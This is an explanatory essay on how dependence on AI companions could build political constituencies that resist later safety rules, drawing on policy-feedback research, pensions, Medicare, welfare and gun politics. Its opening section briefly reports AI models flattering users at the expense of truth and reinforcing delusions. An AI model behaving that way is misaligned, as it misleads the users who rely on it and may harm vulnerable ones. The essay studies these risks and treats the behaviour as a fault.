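# How dependence on AI companions could create constituencies that block later safety rules

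## The argument and the political science it rests on

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell chatbots for that purpose, and many people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT in the same way. A model may agree with its users and flatter them at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy, or it may reinforce a user's delusion. An AI product is misaligned if it behaves in ways that its makers did not intend or that do not serve its users. The company can retrain the model, restrict it or withdraw it from users altogether (model retirement), and lawmakers can require the company to act.

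Later safety rules for AI companions may become harder to introduce as more people come to depend on them. People who rely on a pension or a legal right have often organised to keep it, and politicians have learned to leave it alone. Users of AI companions might do the same, forming a constituency, a group that shares a stake in a policy or product and acts politically to protect it. If they were strong enough, the result would be lock-in, where an arrangement has become much harder to change, politically or practically, than it was at the start.

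Dependence here can be emotional or economic. Emotional reliance means depending on an AI system for comfort, company or help managing one's feelings. Economic reliance means depending on an AI system, or on the industry that makes it, for work, income, savings or public revenue. Both may lead to resistance to the same rule, for example from a lonely subscriber and from a pension fund that owns shares in the company.

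### Five steps, each of which can fail

The argument is a chain:

1. Many people come to rely on an AI system.
2. Someone finds a fault in it.
3. Correcting the fault takes away something those people value.
4. They organise.
5. Lawmakers or the company give way.

Use may be wide but shallow, so that most users would readily switch to another product. The fault may stay hidden or in dispute, in which case nobody proposes a correction and there is nothing to resist, though the fault remains. The third step depends on whether the fault is itself what attracts users. A company can fix a leak of private messages without taking away anything users want. Sycophancy is different because some users like the flattery, and a model that stops flattering them will seem colder.

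People who do lose something may still grieve in private, because they are embarrassed or know nobody else in the same position. Lawmakers also often ignore organised groups. If each step has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, the whole chain completes only about one time in three. But companies change their products frequently, so the chain has many chances to run.

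### How a policy changes its own politics

Most of the theory behind steps four and five comes from research on policy feedback, the process by which a policy changes who takes part in politics and what they want, and so shapes later policy. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider expressed the idea in 1935, writing that "new policies create a new politics". By the early 1990s the label covered many different claims, which Pierson (1993) sorted into two mechanisms in *When Effect Becomes Cause*.

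Resource effects are the means and the reasons to act that people get from a policy. The reasons are mostly benefits worth defending. After Congress first made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised and demanded even better ones. The means can be money, access to officials or a ready-made organisation. Sweden put trade unions in charge of unemployment funds, which gave workers a private reason to join a union. Union membership rose quickly and stayed high in the countries that chose this design. Every member of a group gains from its lobbying whether or not they contributed, so many people contribute nothing. A benefit that only members receive, which economists call a selective incentive, gives them a reason to contribute. Companion users have no obvious equivalent, but they do have a company with money, a motive and a way of reaching every one of them.

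Resource effects can also produce lock-in. Pierson borrowed this part of the theory from economic historians, whose standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which stayed in use after better layouts appeared because typists and manufacturers had already settled on it. The economist Brian Arthur had identified four conditions that favour lock-in: set-up costs are high, people get better at using a technology with practice, each person gains when others choose the same one, and people choose the one they expect to prevail. Pierson applied these conditions to public policy and added that lock-in is most likely where people make large investments they cannot easily reverse.

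AI companions meet some of these conditions. Someone who has spent two years telling a companion about their marriage and job has made an investment that they may not be able to transfer to a rival product. But a companion is hardly more useful when other people have the same one, so the pressure towards a common standard looks weak.

Pierson's other mechanism is the interpretive effect, in which people learn from a policy what their interests are, who their allies might be and whether their representatives look after them. To learn this, they must notice a change (visibility) and be able to connect it with a decision and whoever made it (traceability). It also helps if the people affected are in touch with one another, as dairy farmers are and people who lose a disability payment mostly are not.

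Users will easily notice if an AI companion's manner changes overnight, and those who meet in online forums are closer to the dairy farmers than to the disability claimants. The change is harder to trace to the government, because many users will blame the company even if a law prompted it to alter its model.

### Losses, and who notices them

Two further ideas explain why a small group can beat a large one. The first is that the costs of a rule may fall on a few people while its benefits spread thinly over many. The second is that people may not connect an effect to the policy that caused it. Pierson's example is the tariff. Producers see at once what a tariff does for their profits, whereas consumers may dislike high prices but seldom trace them to trade policy. A safety rule for AI companions creates the same imbalance, and its benefits are even harder to see. Users who lose a feature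 know exactly what they have lost, while most of the people the rule saves from harm will never find out that they were in danger.

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, adds to this. If losses count double, a rule that takes something worth 10 from a user and gives back protection worth 15 feels like a loss of 5, even though it leaves the user 5 better off. An arrangement therefore gains defenders just by being in place, and it may take a large shock to build a majority for changing it.

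The threat of loss can also mobilize people who had shown no interest in politics. *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, by Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu, makes this argument about the American health insurance law of 2010. It argues that a credible threat to a policy makes the policy more salient and triggers loss aversion, which strengthens policy feedback even where partisanship is strong. If the same holds for AI companions, users' silence now is weak evidence of how they will behave if someone proposes to change the product.

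In 2015, the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver drew attention to the opposite effect, self-undermining feedback, in which the losses a policy imposes create opponents and weaken it over time. This can begin when an organised group suffers losses that nobody foresaw, when politicians see a chance to win votes from a public that resents its losses, or when new alternatives emerge. All of these could happen with AI companions. Parents of children harmed by a chatbot have also suffered losses, and they may fight harder than any subscriber. A safer product that users like equally well would remove much of the reason to defend the old one.

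Rules create opponents whether or not anyone depends on the product. Pierson cites the American regulations of the early 1970s, which applied to many industries at once and so made executives aware of their common interests. New business lobbies formed and old ones revived. Part of the resistance to any AI law will come from businesses reacting to regulation in this way, and it would be a mistake to attribute that part to users who depend on AI companions.

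### How large the effects are

Pierson acknowledged that the evidence available in 1993 consisted of illustrations. It showed that policy feedback could happen but gave little idea of how often. *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics* (Larsen, 2019) collected 578 estimates from 65 published studies of how particular policies affect individuals' political attitudes and behaviour.

Most of the estimates did not reach statistical significance. An estimate is usually considered significant if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error. Larsen could calculate this ratio for 451 estimates, and the median was 1.62. Larsen could also put 94 estimates on a common scale, where the average effect was 0.13. This means that when the measure of policy moves by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the attitude or behaviour moves by about an eighth of a standard deviation. The largest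 effect was 0.73.

Policies affected participation more than opinions. In Larsen's simplest model, the expected effect is about 0.17 for political engagement and 0.07 for general political attitudes. This fits the five-step argument well, because the argument depends more on people acting than on people changing their minds. But Larsen found no sign that policies have stronger effects on people who experience them personally, which fits the argument badly. Few of the studies, however, had followed the same people as their experience changed.

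These numbers probably overstate the support for the theory, since journals tend to prefer positive results and Larsen counted only published work. Most of the studies also compared people at a single point in time, so it is hard to tell whether the policy changed people or whether those under different policies already differed. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, a panel study that followed Americans through the introduction of the Affordable Care Act, similarly found that feedback does not always occur and that partisanship or distrust of government can offset it.

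The review covers only individuals in the general public, so it cannot settle how organised groups behave. An average can also hide a minority whose behaviour changes a great deal, and that minority may be enough to block safety rules.

### A worked example

Suppose 60 percent of voters favour a hypothetical rule restricting AI companions, but only 1 in 100 of them will let it decide their vote. These supporters make up 0.6 percent of the electorate. Another 5 percent of voters oppose the rule, and 4 in 10 of them will let it decide their vote. These opponents make up 2.0 percent of the electorate. Assume that these supporters would otherwise have backed someone other than the legislator who passes the rule, and that these opponents would otherwise have backed that legislator. Although voters favour the rule by twelve to one, the legislator gains 0.6 points and loses 2.0 by passing it, a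 net loss of 1.4 points.

| Change to the example | Votes gained (% of electorate) | Votes lost (% of electorate) | Net result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 2.0 | −1.4 |
| Support rises from 60% to 90% | 0.9 | 2.0 | −1.1 |
| 5 in 100 supporters vote on the rule | 3.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Only 1 in 10 opponents votes on it | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Four fifths of opponents keep what they have and drop their opposition | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

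Persuading more people to favour the rule hardly helps, but the result flips in the rule's favour once slightly more than 1 in 30 of its supporters care enough to base their vote on it. A widely reported death or a campaign by bereaved parents might make that happen. The result also flips if fewer than 12 in 100 opponents base their vote on the rule.

The last row shows the appeal of exempting existing users, so that a rule or change applies to newcomers but current users or owners keep what they have. This removes most of the opposition at once. But if the product is misaligned, the exemption leaves the fault in place for the people who rely on it most.

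The whole example depends on the assumed figure of 4 in 10, which is very high for any issue. Larsen's averages give no reason to expect it of companion users. Many users are also too young to vote, and a legislator in a safe seat can lose 1.4 points without risking defeat.

### Who makes the argument about AI

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the fullest statement of the argument. Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must, and lists fifteen ways they could lose that ability. Most are technical, such as the spread of untracked chips or training methods that need less computing power. Five are political, including "societal dependence and public support".

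Barnett argues that as AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life, the immediate drawbacks of restraint become more obvious, even where the risks of continuing are greater. Investors will have staked large sums on continued progress. The public may come to support AI because it does dangerous work, helps medicine or serves as a companion or assistant in their personal lives. Governments could then face popular opposition to restraint. Barnett rates this pathway "difficult" to reverse, the middle grade on a scale from "reversible" to "almost impossible". Barnett rates the political influence of AI companies "reversible", but lists each of these two pathways as making the other worse in a table of how the pathways interact.

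Barnett also concedes that job losses or the misuse of AI by malicious actors might turn opinion the other way, which would be self-undermining feedback. A short passage mentions AI companions briefly, with no evidence about how their users behave politically. The passage draws partly on the broader thesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people lose influence step by step as AI takes over the roles that gave them influence. A narrower worry, that attachment to a chatbot could grow faster than the power to regulate it, surfaced after users protested OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025.

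Barnett wants governments to be able to stop the training of more dangerous models, and suggests that people should ideally keep using the existing ones, partly because that would be politically easier. This effectively exempts existing users, which is sensible for Barnett's purpose but doesn't help when an existing model, such as a faulty AI companion, needs correcting.

### A companion is a private product

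The main weakness of the analogy is that policy feedback is a theory about public policies, whereas AI companions are commercial products. Only a legislature can take away a pensioner's legal claim, and it usually does so in public and after a fight. A company can change a companion without asking its subscribers, and may do so for reasons of cost that have nothing to do with safety. Users who dislike the change can try a competitor, which pensioners cannot do. The company and its users are also unreliable allies, since they may oppose a regulator together and then fight each other a few months later over the retirement of a model.

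Private benefits can have political effects much like those of public ones. American employers' health and pension plans have shaped and constrained reform for decades. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) makes a more direct argument about technology firms. It describes "platform power", the influence of large companies through which great numbers of consumers get goods, services and information. Policymakers defer to these companies mainly because consumers depend on them, rather than because of lobbying. According to a summary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, consumers come to rely on the convenience and build it into their daily lives, and a firm can gain this influence without being anywhere near a monopoly.

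Companies can also call on that loyalty deliberately. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, an interview with Thelen, gives the example of Google using its own services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news.

Platform power fills part of the gap, but it rests on convenience, and people don't grieve when they lose a search engine. Evidence is needed to show whether emotional reliance produces stronger political loyalty than convenience does, or only more painful private losses. Because a product differs from a policy, users can either press lawmakers to drop a rule or press the company to undo a change. The company may give in more easily, since it loses revenue as soon as users leave.

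### Five questions and a scale of outcomes

Older disputes offer a way of testing the argument. Old-age benefits, guns, gambling machines and bans on consumer products all involved people who stood to lose something they relied on or enjoyed, and their outcomes are known. The AI cases date only from 2023 to 2026, and some are still moving. The same five questions apply to all of them:

- Who relied on the thing?
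- Who organised, and who paid?
- What rule or change did someone propose?
- What came of it?
- What made the resistance succeed or fail?

When users and an industry resist the same rule, it is easy to credit the users because they make the better story, even though the industry may have been responsible for the outcome. The question about money helps guard against this error.

For the fourth question there are five possible results, which together make up the scale of outcomes:

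- **No effect:** the rule or change goes ahead as planned.
- **Delay:** it goes ahead late.
- **Dilution:** it goes ahead in a weaker form.
- **Exemption for existing users:** newcomers face it, while current users or owners keep what they have.
- **Reversal:** lawmakers or the company abandon it, or undo it after it has taken effect.

The results are only roughly in order of increasing success for the resisters, since a ten-year delay can be worth more than a small dilution, and one dispute can produce several results in turn. The scale also misses rules that no legislator dared to propose, because they leave no bill, protest or outcome to record. Pierson observed that lock-in often leads to an absence of conflict, because the alternatives drop out of discussion. A set of visible disputes will therefore tend to understate how much a constituency has already won.

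## Social Security, Medicare and welfare: when people who rely on a benefit defend it

American pensioners are the best-known case of people defending a benefit they live on. Congress created Social Security, the federal old-age pension, in 1935. At first it paid modest sums to a fraction of retired people, and as late as the 1950s older Americans were less active in politics than younger ones. By the 1970s nearly all older Americans drew a pension, and it kept almost all of them out of poverty. By the early 1980s they were more likely than younger people to vote, give money to campaigns and contact officials.

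The political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell attributes much of this change to the pension itself. The *Introduction* to Campbell's book *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) describes a loop in which a growing programme makes pensioners better able to act politically, they use that ability to fight off cuts, and the programme keeps growing. Campbell's *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* explains that the pension gave people a steady income and, by letting them stop working, free time. Their standard of living now depended visibly on government decisions, so they had a reason to follow politics. They also became a recognisable group. Most old people had previously had to keep working, and little distinguished them from other adults. Once they all drew the same benefit, parties and campaigners could appeal to them together.

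AARP, a membership organisation for older Americans, did much of the organising. About half of pensioners belonged to it, according to *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell, 2002). AARP offers discounts and insurance as well as lobbying, so people have a private reason to pay dues. But its members were richer and better educated than other pensioners, so AARP cannot fully explain why poorer pensioners became active.

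### Why poorer pensioners were unusually active

In 1996, pensioners were 7 percent more likely to vote than people aged 35 to 64 and 27 percent more likely than people under 35. Twelve percent of them gave money to a campaign, compared with 9 percent of people aged 35 to 64 and 3 percent of people under 35. They participated more despite having less education and lower family incomes. In a 1990 survey that Campbell used, a third of pensioners had not finished high school, compared with 9 percent of people aged 35 to 49, and their family income averaged just over $24,000, compared with almost $46,000. Free time partly made up for these disadvantages, since pensioners reported more than 12 free hours a day and people aged 35 to 49 reported five. Pensioners' households were also smaller, so their income per person was 88 percent of the younger group's.

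Americans usually participate more in politics as their income rises. Campbell expected Social Security to be an exception, because poorer pensioners depend on it more. In 1992 the poorest two fifths of pensioners got over 80 percent of their income from the programme, while the richest fifth got 18 percent. A 1990 survey asked 235 people aged 65 or over whether, in the previous five years, they had complained to an official about Social Security payments, considered a candidate's position on the payments when voting, or given to a campaign partly out of concern about them. The likelihood of complaining fell steeply as income rose. Voting and giving with Social Security in mind were most common at moderate incomes and rarest among the rich.

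This is suggestive, but 235 people is a small sample, and complaints were rare even among the poorest, at no more than about 6 in 100 over five years. Asking about a missing cheque would also have counted as a complaint, and people who live on the cheque have more reason to ask. So the result is better evidence that dependence makes people speak up than that it makes them defend a policy.

Poorer pensioners also had advantages that other poor Americans lacked. They had paid into the system while they worked, so they felt no shame in defending it. President Franklin Roosevelt said these contributions gave them a "legal, moral, and political right" to their benefits. Political parties contacted poorer pensioners about as often as rich ones, but among younger people they concentrated on the rich. Thousands of senior centres and meal programmes also brought pensioners together. Campbell cites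 a 1960s study in which 68 percent of the members of old people's welfare clubs thought older people should organise to demand their rights, compared with 39 percent of non-members. Some of that gap may be because people with such views were more likely to join.

Some of the activism around Social Security came before the heavy dependence that is supposed to explain it. Yellin's *Bringing the Constituents Back In* describes massive letter-writing campaigns in the 1950s, when the programme was still small. Pensioners also don't vote as a bloc. Robert Binstock, a scholar of ageing, told Harvard Magazine that older people divide their votes among candidates in about the same proportions as younger people do. Their power comes mainly from how they respond to threats to their pensions.

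### The cuts of 1981

In May 1981, the Reagan administration proposed a wide-ranging package of changes to Social Security. The most controversial, according to Svahn and Ross's *Social Security Amendments of 1983*, would have reduced the pensions of people who retired before 65 by more than the existing rules did. (Svahn ran the Social Security Administration at the time.) The administration also wanted to delay the yearly increase for inflation.

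Pensioners responded by sending Congress a surge of letters, and the administration soon dropped the proposals. The Senate rejected the plan by 96 votes to 0, according to People's World, a left-wing newspaper.

Many other Americans shared the letter writers' view. Polls in a White House file at the Reagan Library showed that three in ten households included someone who drew Social Security, and that more than six in ten Americans wanted the benefits protected at all costs. The president's opponents also saw a political opportunity. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders About the Social Security System*, Reagan (1981) accused them of "opportunistic political maneuvering" that played on people's fears. Most of the public already wanted to keep the programme, so it is hard to say how much difference pensioners' own activity made.

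A smaller dispute that year ended in a compromise. The 1981 budget law had cut the minimum benefit, a floor for people with low entitlements. In September Reagan asked Congress to restore it for existing recipients, and Congress did so in December. Because the exemption covered only those recipients, the government kept some of the saving.

### The 1983 amendments: a cut that passed

Two years after the failed package, Congress passed a substantial cut to future pensions. Without new legislation, the system could not have paid full benefits on time from July 1983. Reagan had appointed a commission under the economist Alan Greenspan, but it had not agreed on a plan by its last formal meeting in December 1982. A handful of members then negotiated privately with White House officials. Their package mixed tax rises with benefit cuts and closed about two thirds of the long-term gap (Huston and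 Nuschler, 2022, *Social Security*).

Congress had to find the remaining third. Representative J. J. Pickle, a Texas Democrat, proposed raising the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, and the House agreed by 228 votes to 202. Claude Pepper, who chaired the House committee on ageing, proposed a higher payroll tax from 2010 instead. The House rejected that by 296 votes to 132.

The retirement age was set to rise slowly, over 44 years, reaching 67 in 2027. It would be 66 for people born between 1943 and 1954, who were 40 at most in 1983, and 67 for people born in 1960 or later, who were 23 at most. People could still retire at 62, but on 70 percent of a full pension instead of 80, which is an eighth less. Opponents on the commission calculated, in the Social Security Administration's *Appendix C of the 1983 Greenspan Commission on Social Security Reform* (1983), that an age of 67 amounted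 to a 13 percent cut. They pointed out that it fell on the young, who were also going to pay more in.

People already drawing a pension lost nothing from the higher age, and those who did lose would not feel it for decades. There are signs that older people would accept such a bargain. Time's *A conference on their problems turns into a political rumble* reports that a 1981 national conference on ageing backed nearly all the goals of a consortium of 25 elderly groups but did not entirely rule out cuts for future recipients. Reagan had urged that position on the delegates, so they may not have taken it entirely freely.

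A long phase-in is only part of the explanation, because the 1983 law also took money from existing pensioners. It delayed their inflation increase by six months. On a pension of $400 a month, a 3.5 percent increase is worth $14 a month, so the delay cost $84 in the first year. Better-off pensioners also began to pay income tax on up to half of their benefits. Pensioners put up with these losses partly because everyone's cheque would have been at risk within months if Congress had done nothing. Robert Ball, a former head of Social Security who took part in the private talks, gave that threat as one reason the talks succeeded. Another was that Reagan and the Democratic Speaker of the House avoided committing themselves in public until the last day.

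AI companions face no such deadline. If a legislature fails to pass a safety rule, users keep what they have, so nothing forces them to compare a small loss with a larger one.

The higher pension age has survived for more than four decades, but Congress has repealed another cut from 1983, which reduced benefits for workers who also had a pension from a job outside Social Security. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security*, a chronology of major decisions since 1935, records the repeal by the Congress that sat from 2023 to early 2025. Those workers could see the reduction in their own payments and knew who else it affected, whereas someone born in 1960 never had a full pension at 65 to lose.

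The pension's defenders may also have hurt their own interests by resisting change so successfully. The programme's trustees have projected a long-term shortfall every year since 1984, but Congress has passed no major Social Security reform since 1983. It did not act on the pension proposals that presidential commissions made in 2001 and 2010. According to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Social Security Reform Lessons from the Greenspan Commission*, every recipient's benefit will fall by 22 percent in 2032 unless lawmakers act.

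### The Medicare law that pensioners overturned

Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65, left some patients with ruinous bills after a long illness. In 1988 Congress tried to limit these bills with the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act. The act promised unlimited hospital care once a patient had paid for the first day, capped what patients paid their doctors, and covered prescription drugs for the first time.

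At Reagan's insistence, the elderly were to pay the full cost of Medicare's catastrophic care program. Everyone on Medicare paid a flat premium, which was $4 a month in 1989 and would rise to $10.20 by 1993, and the 40 percent who owed federal income tax also paid a surtax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Backed by White House, Senators Vow Not to Repeal Catastrophic Care Program*. The surtax rose with income up to a limit of $800 in 1989, and the limit was to rise each year, according to the Pink Sheet's *Medicare Catastrophic Care Premiums May Be Reduced*. A pensioner who owed no income tax therefore paid $48 in 1989, and one at the limit paid $848.

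*The Rise and Fall of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act* (Moon 1990) found that the act would have lowered out-of-pocket costs for the poorest 70 percent of people on Medicare, even after the new premiums. If the surtax fell on the richest 40 percent and only the richest 30 percent lost overall, about one person in ten would have paid the surtax and still come out ahead.

Many of the richer pensioners were paying for cover they already had. The Heritage Foundation's *Catastrophic Health Legislation*, which argued against the bill before it passed, estimated that about 12 million people would owe the surtax and said that three quarters of the elderly already had private policies for most of these costs. It also criticized the bill for omitting long-term nursing care, the expense that could ruin even a well-insured family.

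The timetable made things worse because pensioners could see the law's costs well before its benefits were clear to most of them. The surtax applied from 1989, but the ceiling on doctors' bills would begin only in 1990 and the full drug benefit in 1991, according to the Social Security Administration's *Premiums in Effect for 1989* (1990).

*Dealing with the Protests Over the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act* (Haislmaier 1989), written for the Heritage Foundation during the protests, reported that the volume and persistence of angry letters and phone calls surprised many members of Congress. The Los Angeles Times (1989) judged that the best-informed and best-organised pensioners drove the law's repeal, while those who stood to gain most from the law either did not realise it or kept quiet. AARP had supported the law but could not calm the protests. California Healthline's *When Health Repeal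 Was Catastrophic* attributes the repeal to both public anger and "industry firepower".

Some in Congress tried to save the law by weakening it. Senator Lloyd Bentsen suggested lowering the surtax cap for 1989 from $800 to $500, after new estimates showed that the surtax would raise more than the programme needed. The Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Care May Be Close to Repeal Due to Opposition by Elderly* reported that by September House leaders were admitting that repeal was possible. Congress voted in November to repeal the law, including both the surtax and the new hospital benefits, and the repeal became law in December 1989.

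The people who rejected the new Medicare benefits were mostly not the people the benefits would have helped, though the episode is often remembered as the elderly rejecting help. This seems to contradict Campbell's finding that poorer pensioners are more active than richer ones on Social Security. The difference is probably that poorer pensioners had been living on Social Security for years, whereas most of the new Medicare benefits had not yet started, and richer pensioners faced an immediate loss.

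A similar conflict could arise over a rule that limits emotionally intense conversations with AI companions. The rule would inconvenience many users to protect the few who are in danger. The users best able to campaign against it may be confident, articulate people who have never come to harm and resent being restricted by a protection they don't think they need. The users it protects may say nothing, and legislators could mistake the campaigners' views for those of all users.

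### Welfare recipients, who lost

Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) paid cash to poor families, many of whom depended on it heavily. In 1996 Congress replaced it with a programme that had work requirements and a lifetime limit on benefits. Recipients had no equivalent of AARP, and their resistance did not change the outcome. This suggests that relying on a benefit does not by itself give people the power to protect it.

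Part of the reason is how recipients got the money. Pensioners qualify by age and work record, but AFDC recipients had to answer a caseworker's probing personal questions, and the caseworker's control over their benefits could seem arbitrary. Campbell (2012), in *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, summarises research by the political scientist Joe Soss, who found that this experience led recipients to mistrust government in general as well as the welfare office. They were less likely to believe that government would respond to people like them, and speaking up seemed futile. They took part in politics even less than their low incomes and education would predict, and the payments were too small to offset the discouragement.

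Soss's work helps to explain why recipients were quiet, but they might have lost even if they had been louder and well organised. The public supported the time limits and work requirements, and recipients were unpopular. Soss and Sanford Schram found that the reform did not improve public opinion of the programme or of the people on it.

Stigma does not always keep people out of politics, however. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* examines Old Age Assistance, a means-tested payment to the elderly poor that began under Roosevelt. Generous payments raised turnout despite the programme's heavy stigma. They also hurt Roosevelt's results in Republican-leaning counties, because some of the people they brought to the polls were Republicans. So a benefit can make people more politically active without making them loyal to whoever provided it.

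### Which group companion users resemble

The groups that won had time and money, a claim that other people respected, and some way of acting together. Relying on a benefit gave them a motive to defend it, but they also needed these advantages to have political power. Greater need does not explain their success, because welfare recipients needed their benefit at least as much as pensioners needed theirs, and most of the pensioners who overturned the Medicare law could have afforded the surtax.

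Companion users are in a weaker political position than pensioners on most of these counts. Social Security gave its recipients an income and free time, while a companion takes up its users' time and often requires a paid subscription. Pensioners can say that they earned their benefit over a working life, but subscribers have paid only for that month's service. Stigma makes users more like welfare recipients, since someone who hides a chatbot relationship from their family is unlikely to describe it to a legislator or sign a petition. Users also have no organization like AARP to lobby for them, and the company behind the product is an unreliable substitute.

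Companion users may learn something quite different from complaining than AFDC recipients did, though. Welfare offices had little to lose by ignoring recipients, but a companion company wants its users' money, and if it undoes an unpopular change, they learn that protest works. They can also complain online under a false name, which shields them from some of the stigma.

People who use a general assistant for emotional support are better placed to defend it than subscribers to a romantic chatbot, because they can describe it as a tool for work or study without mentioning their attachment to it. If a powerful constituency forms, it will probably form among these users first, and they will talk more about privacy and adult choice than about love.

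## Gun owners and American gun laws

Guns resemble AI companions more closely than pensions do, because people buy both guns and AI companions from private companies. American gun owners have still managed to defend their access to guns. After the mid-1990s, Congress went almost thirty years without passing a significant new restriction. The National Rifle Association (NRA), founded in 1871, did much of the organising. Members' dues funded much of this work, and gun makers also contributed.

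### How a product became an identity

People don't usually vote on the basis of a product they own, such as a ladder. To find out how guns became an exception, the political scientist Matthew Lacombe read the NRA's main magazine, American Rifleman, from 1930 to 2008. According to Northwestern University's *The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners*, the material included more than 900 issues, with 422 editorials on gun control. Lacombe compared the editorials with more than 3,200 letters about guns printed over the same period in four newspapers in New York, Chicago, Atlanta and Arizona. Some back issues survived only on microfilm or at the NRA's headquarters, so he scanned them and converted the pages to text for statistical analysis.

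Four in five of the editorials promoted a shared identity for gun owners. The magazine often described them with words such as "law abiding", "peaceable", "patriotic" and "honest". Gun Culture 2.0's *On “The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners” by the National Rifle Association* (2020) points out that most of these words have no natural connection with guns. Columbia Journalism Review's *What can we learn from decades of NRA editorials?* (2018) describes a 2002 editorial against a bill on gun-show sales. The editorial called would-be buyers "peaceable Americans" and the bill's supporters "our enemies", and ended by urging readers to contact Congress.

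Gun owners wrote to newspapers in much the same terms. Lacombe reported in Good Authority (2017) that nearly two thirds of pro-gun letters used identity language, compared with far fewer than half of the letters favouring regulation. The pro-gun letters took up new themes after the editorials did, and the flattering descriptions also appeared in the magazine before they appeared in the letters.

This order of events makes it less likely that the magazine just echoed its readers, and Lacombe concludes that the NRA shaped gun owners' identity. But the magazine and the letter writers could both have been following someone else, such as conservative politicians, and Lacombe accepts that the NRA borrowed themes from rural life and military service. Some people might also have used the NRA's phrases in letters they would have written anyway. So the study is better evidence that the NRA taught gun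 owners how to talk about themselves than that it made them politically active.

Another study, by Lacombe and Howat, measured how strongly people identify as gun owners. Those with a stronger identity tended to have more contact with the NRA and take part in more gun-related social activities. The strength of this identity also predicted people's readiness to act against gun regulation, independently of whether they owned a gun. Enthusiasts seek out the NRA, so here too the identity could be either a cause or a result of the contact. The NRA's firearms programmes draw more than a million participants a year, many of whom come to learn or practise shooting and hear the NRA's political views while there.

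### How active gun owners are

Gun owners are more active on gun policy than non-owners, but by less than their reputation suggests. Pew Research Center's *Supporters of stricter gun laws are less likely to contact elected officials* (2017) reports a survey in which 21 percent of owners had at some time contacted a public official about gun policy, compared with 12 percent of non-owners. The gap in donations was wider, with 28 percent of owners and 10 percent of non-owners having given money to an organisation that takes a position on guns.

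About three in ten American adults own a gun. Owners are more likely than non-owners to have contacted an official, but there are fewer of them, so out of every 100 adults, about six owners and eight non-owners have done so.

Their lead used to be larger. In *Why Do Issues “Whose Time Has Come” Stick Around?*, Goss and Lacombe compared three surveys, sorting people into pro-gun and pro-control camps by their views on carrying concealed weapons.

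| Survey | Pro-gun people who had contacted an official | Pro-control people who had | Pro-gun share of the two camps' contacts or of all contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 (previous five years) | 6.9% | 4.0% | 57.7% |
| 2017 (previous year) | 6.3% | 6.0% | 47.6% |
| 2018 (previous year) | 6.3% | 7.9% | 39.6% |

Letters to newspapers changed in the same direction. Until the mid-2000s, pro-gun letters outnumbered pro-control letters by two or three to one, but by about 2010 the ratio had generally reversed. Goss and Lacombe attribute the change to frequent mass shootings, growing hostility between the parties, and a backlash against state laws that let people carry guns in more places. The backlash is an example of self-undermining feedback, because gun owners' victories helped to create their opponents. After the letters had begun to shift, the combined budgets of the national gun-control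 groups rose from about $12 million in 2010 to $162 million in 2019. Goss and Lacombe think this sustained activity was pivotal when Congress finally passed a significant gun law in 2022.

Gun owners are also more likely to vote Republican. Mark Joslyn, Donald Haider-Markel and two colleagues at the University of Kansas studied presidential elections from 1972 to 2012. *How gun ownership became a powerful political identity* (2022) reports that the gap between owners and non-owners grew from 11 points in 1972, when 66 percent of owners and 55 percent of non-owners voted for Richard Nixon, to 30 points in 2012, when 56 percent of owners and 26 percent of non-owners voted for Mitt Romney. The gap was 24 points in 2016. Owners remained more likely to vote Republican after the researchers controlled for race, gender, age, education, rural residence and party. The Trace (2017) reports that only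 party registration, ideology and race predicted votes better than gun ownership did.

This evidence doesn't prove that buying a gun changes anyone's vote. The gap between owners and non-owners widened because the Republican share fell more among non-owners. Between 1972, a landslide year for the party, and 2012, it fell by 29 points among non-owners and 10 points among owners. The University of Kansas's *Gun ownership emerges as a divide, can shape political behavior, study finds* (2017) also attributes much of the increase to non-owners' choices. A product can come to be associated with one party partly because people who don't own it move to the other.

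### The background-check vote of 2013

In December 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Four months later the Senate voted on a proposal by Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Patrick Toomey, a Republican, to require background checks on private gun sales at gun shows and online. Polls put public support at around 90 percent. Senators voted 54 to 46 in favor, but the proposal needed 60 votes and failed.

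Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2013) argue that a minority that cares intensely about guns can matter more to a senator than a majority that cares less. They tested this on Senate gun votes from 1993 to 2010. Because only a third of senators face re-election at a time, they could compare senators who would soon face the voters with those who wouldn't. Democrats became between 15 and 19 percent more likely to vote pro-gun in the last two years of their terms. Senators who were retiring or held very safe seats showed no such change.

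The pattern held after they accounted for campaign contributions, although senators who received more from gun-rights groups were also more likely to vote pro-gun. Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2014) also found in *Guns and Votes* that Democrats switched only in states where the pro-gun group was of intermediate size. That makes sense, because a small group is no threat, and Democrats in states where the group is large were probably voting pro-gun all along.

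They also report that their estimates would have correctly predicted 93 of 99 votes on the 2013 proposal, leaving out the majority leader, Harry Reid. But guessing that Republicans would vote no and everyone else yes would have got 91 of the 99 right. According to the roll call in ProPublica's *Senate Vote 97*, four Republicans voted for the proposal and 41 against, while 48 Democrats and both independents voted for it and five Democrats against. The timing of senators' switches is much better evidence for the role of intensity than the prediction is.

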